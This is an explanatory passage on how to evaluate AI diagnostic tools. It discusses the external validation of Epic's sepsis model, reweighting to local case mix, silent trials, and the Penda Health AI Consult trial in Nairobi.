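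Evaluations of an AI diagnostician that interviews patients should compare it with a clinician who has a good checklist. A language model that asks every patient 15 questions may do better than a hurried doctor largely because it asks those questions, and a clinic could get that part of the benefit from a printed checklist.

### A sepsis warning in hundreds of hospitals

Epic's medical records software, used by many US hospitals, includes a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted the model widely before outsiders had published much evidence about its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of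 the sepsis cases, and 12% of the alerts were correct.

Wong and colleagues also measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the figure at Michigan was 63%. A lower frequency of sepsis can't explain this drop, because the measure compares one patient from each group regardless of group size. A likelier cause is that Epic's developers had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria and counted only warnings that came before the onset.

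The problem got worse over time. When Covid-19 reached the United States in 2020, daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan turned its alerts off.

Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues supports that advice. It found that the original version's accuracy varied considerably among nine hospitals in a single network. When a 2024 Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after a clinician had ordered a blood culture, the model did no better than chance. It had apparently been relying on signs in the record that doctors already suspected an infection.

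That finding matters for any system trained or tested on hospital records, because those records can contain clues to what earlier doctors suspected. An AI diagnostician choosing tests for a patient no doctor has seen won't have those clues, so the accuracy it showed on the records could disappear.

### Measuring the effect of a change before use

A single average hides most of these problems, so evaluators should report results by hospital, date and diagnosis. In the English trial, doctors at Leeds General Infirmary went from admitting 75% of patients with non-specific pain to admitting 35%. At Whipps Cross in London, where doctors already admitted few of these patients, the share fell only from 29% to 19%. A hospital like Whipps Cross that budgeted for the Leeds reduction would have expected too large a fall in admissions.

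SDBench could report its journal cases by year, because each has a publication date. This is harder for the emergency cases, because PhysioNet shifts the dates by a different amount for each patient to protect privacy. Evaluators can follow the order of events within one patient's care, but they can't use the dates to compare when different patients were treated.

Reweighting the results to realistic disease frequencies, as in the calculation for the Leeds program, costs almost nothing:

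expected accuracy = sum over diseases of (share at the new site × accuracy for that disease)

Reweighting cases to match a clinic's patients works well when the evaluation has many cases of each disease. SDBench's journal set has 304 cases spread over a wide range of diagnoses. If a disease has only one case there but makes up 10% of a clinic's patients, that case determines a tenth of the expected accuracy. Reweighting can't make up for a group with no cases, so evaluators have to add healthy patients and mild illnesses.

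The Boston emergency database is an obvious source of patients without serious illness, because many emergency patients go home. SDBench used only patients the hospital admitted. Evaluators could choose discharged patients who stayed well for months, which would confirm that nothing serious had been missed. But short visits produce less detailed records, so the gatekeeper would have to invent more of the answers.

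An evaluation would also need many healthy patients. If a system is tested on 300 healthy people and gives none of them a false diagnosis, its true rate of false diagnoses could still plausibly be as high as 1%. For a service that sees 10,000 healthy people a month, that would be 100 false diagnoses a month. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 healthy patients with no false diagnoses among them.

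Evaluators can make some tests unavailable to see how a system adapts. For example, the gatekeeper could refuse every MRI request, and the evaluators could compare accuracy, cost and missed diagnoses with the results when all tests are available. The refusals reveal nothing about the case if the same tests are unavailable for every patient and the system has the list at the start. A good system should change its plan, perhaps by ordering an ultrasound or referring the patient earlier, while a poor one might keep requesting the MRI or give the same diagnosis with the same confidence despite having less evidence.

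The last step before use is a *silent trial*, such as the Leeds study of 1971, in which the system works on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. This tests the system on the hospital's real case mix, missing data and misspelled notes, without risking harm to patients from bad advice. A month-long silent trial at each hospital would have shown how often Epic's model was wrong.

Silent trials are less informative about a system that chooses tests in sequence, because the system can't order any. If it selects a CT scan that the doctors don't order, it never gets the result, and the evaluators can't see which tests and diagnosis would have followed. They can still compare its first few choices with the doctors', have it give a diagnosis at several points, and check how confident it was in its wrong diagnoses. A system that does badly on these measures isn't ready to order tests.

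### Trials with real patients

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) report the largest prospective study of a language model in ordinary care. They tested AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the Kenyan company Penda Health. The tool, which Penda developed and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may want to consider, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician must look at before continuing. Penda adapted the tool's instructions to local diseases and Kenyan guidelines, which is a direct way to deal with a change in case mix.

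The study covered 39,849 visits, and the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Independent physicians then reviewed 5,666 of the visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the history and about 10% fewer errors in choosing tests.

These were ordinary patients, most with common complaints, so the results are better evidence about everyday care than SDBench's. But the physicians judged the visits from written notes, a method that seemed to overrate the AI in the Nigerian trial. In Nairobi, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group later said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI helped run the study, which is another reason to want an independent trial that measures patients' health.

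Clinicians with the tool also came to trigger fewer red warnings. They seem to have learned from it, as the English doctors did from feedback in the 1980s. But AI Consult checks a work-up that a clinician is running, so the study can't show how safely a system like MAI-DxO would run one itself.

Microsoft's planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess would come closer to that. It may already be under way, because 박 reports that clinical research with real patients has begun in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital. According to Lapid, the researchers will first test how well the tool triages patients in emergency waiting rooms.

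SDBench doesn't measure triage, which means deciding who needs care most urgently. A system can be unsure whether a patient has a heart attack or a torn artery and still triage correctly, because both need a doctor at once. It can also name a rare disease correctly yet misjudge how long the patient can wait. The study should therefore score urgency separately from diagnosis and count the dangerous cases that the system ranked too low.

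The waiting-room study will supply what SDBench lacks, including many people with nothing seriously wrong, but it will take place at the hospital whose records supplied SDBench's emergency cases. Good results would show that the system can handle real conversations and a realistic case mix at that hospital. To test whether it can handle a change of hospital, the researchers would have to repeat the study somewhere with different patients and records and fewer scanners.
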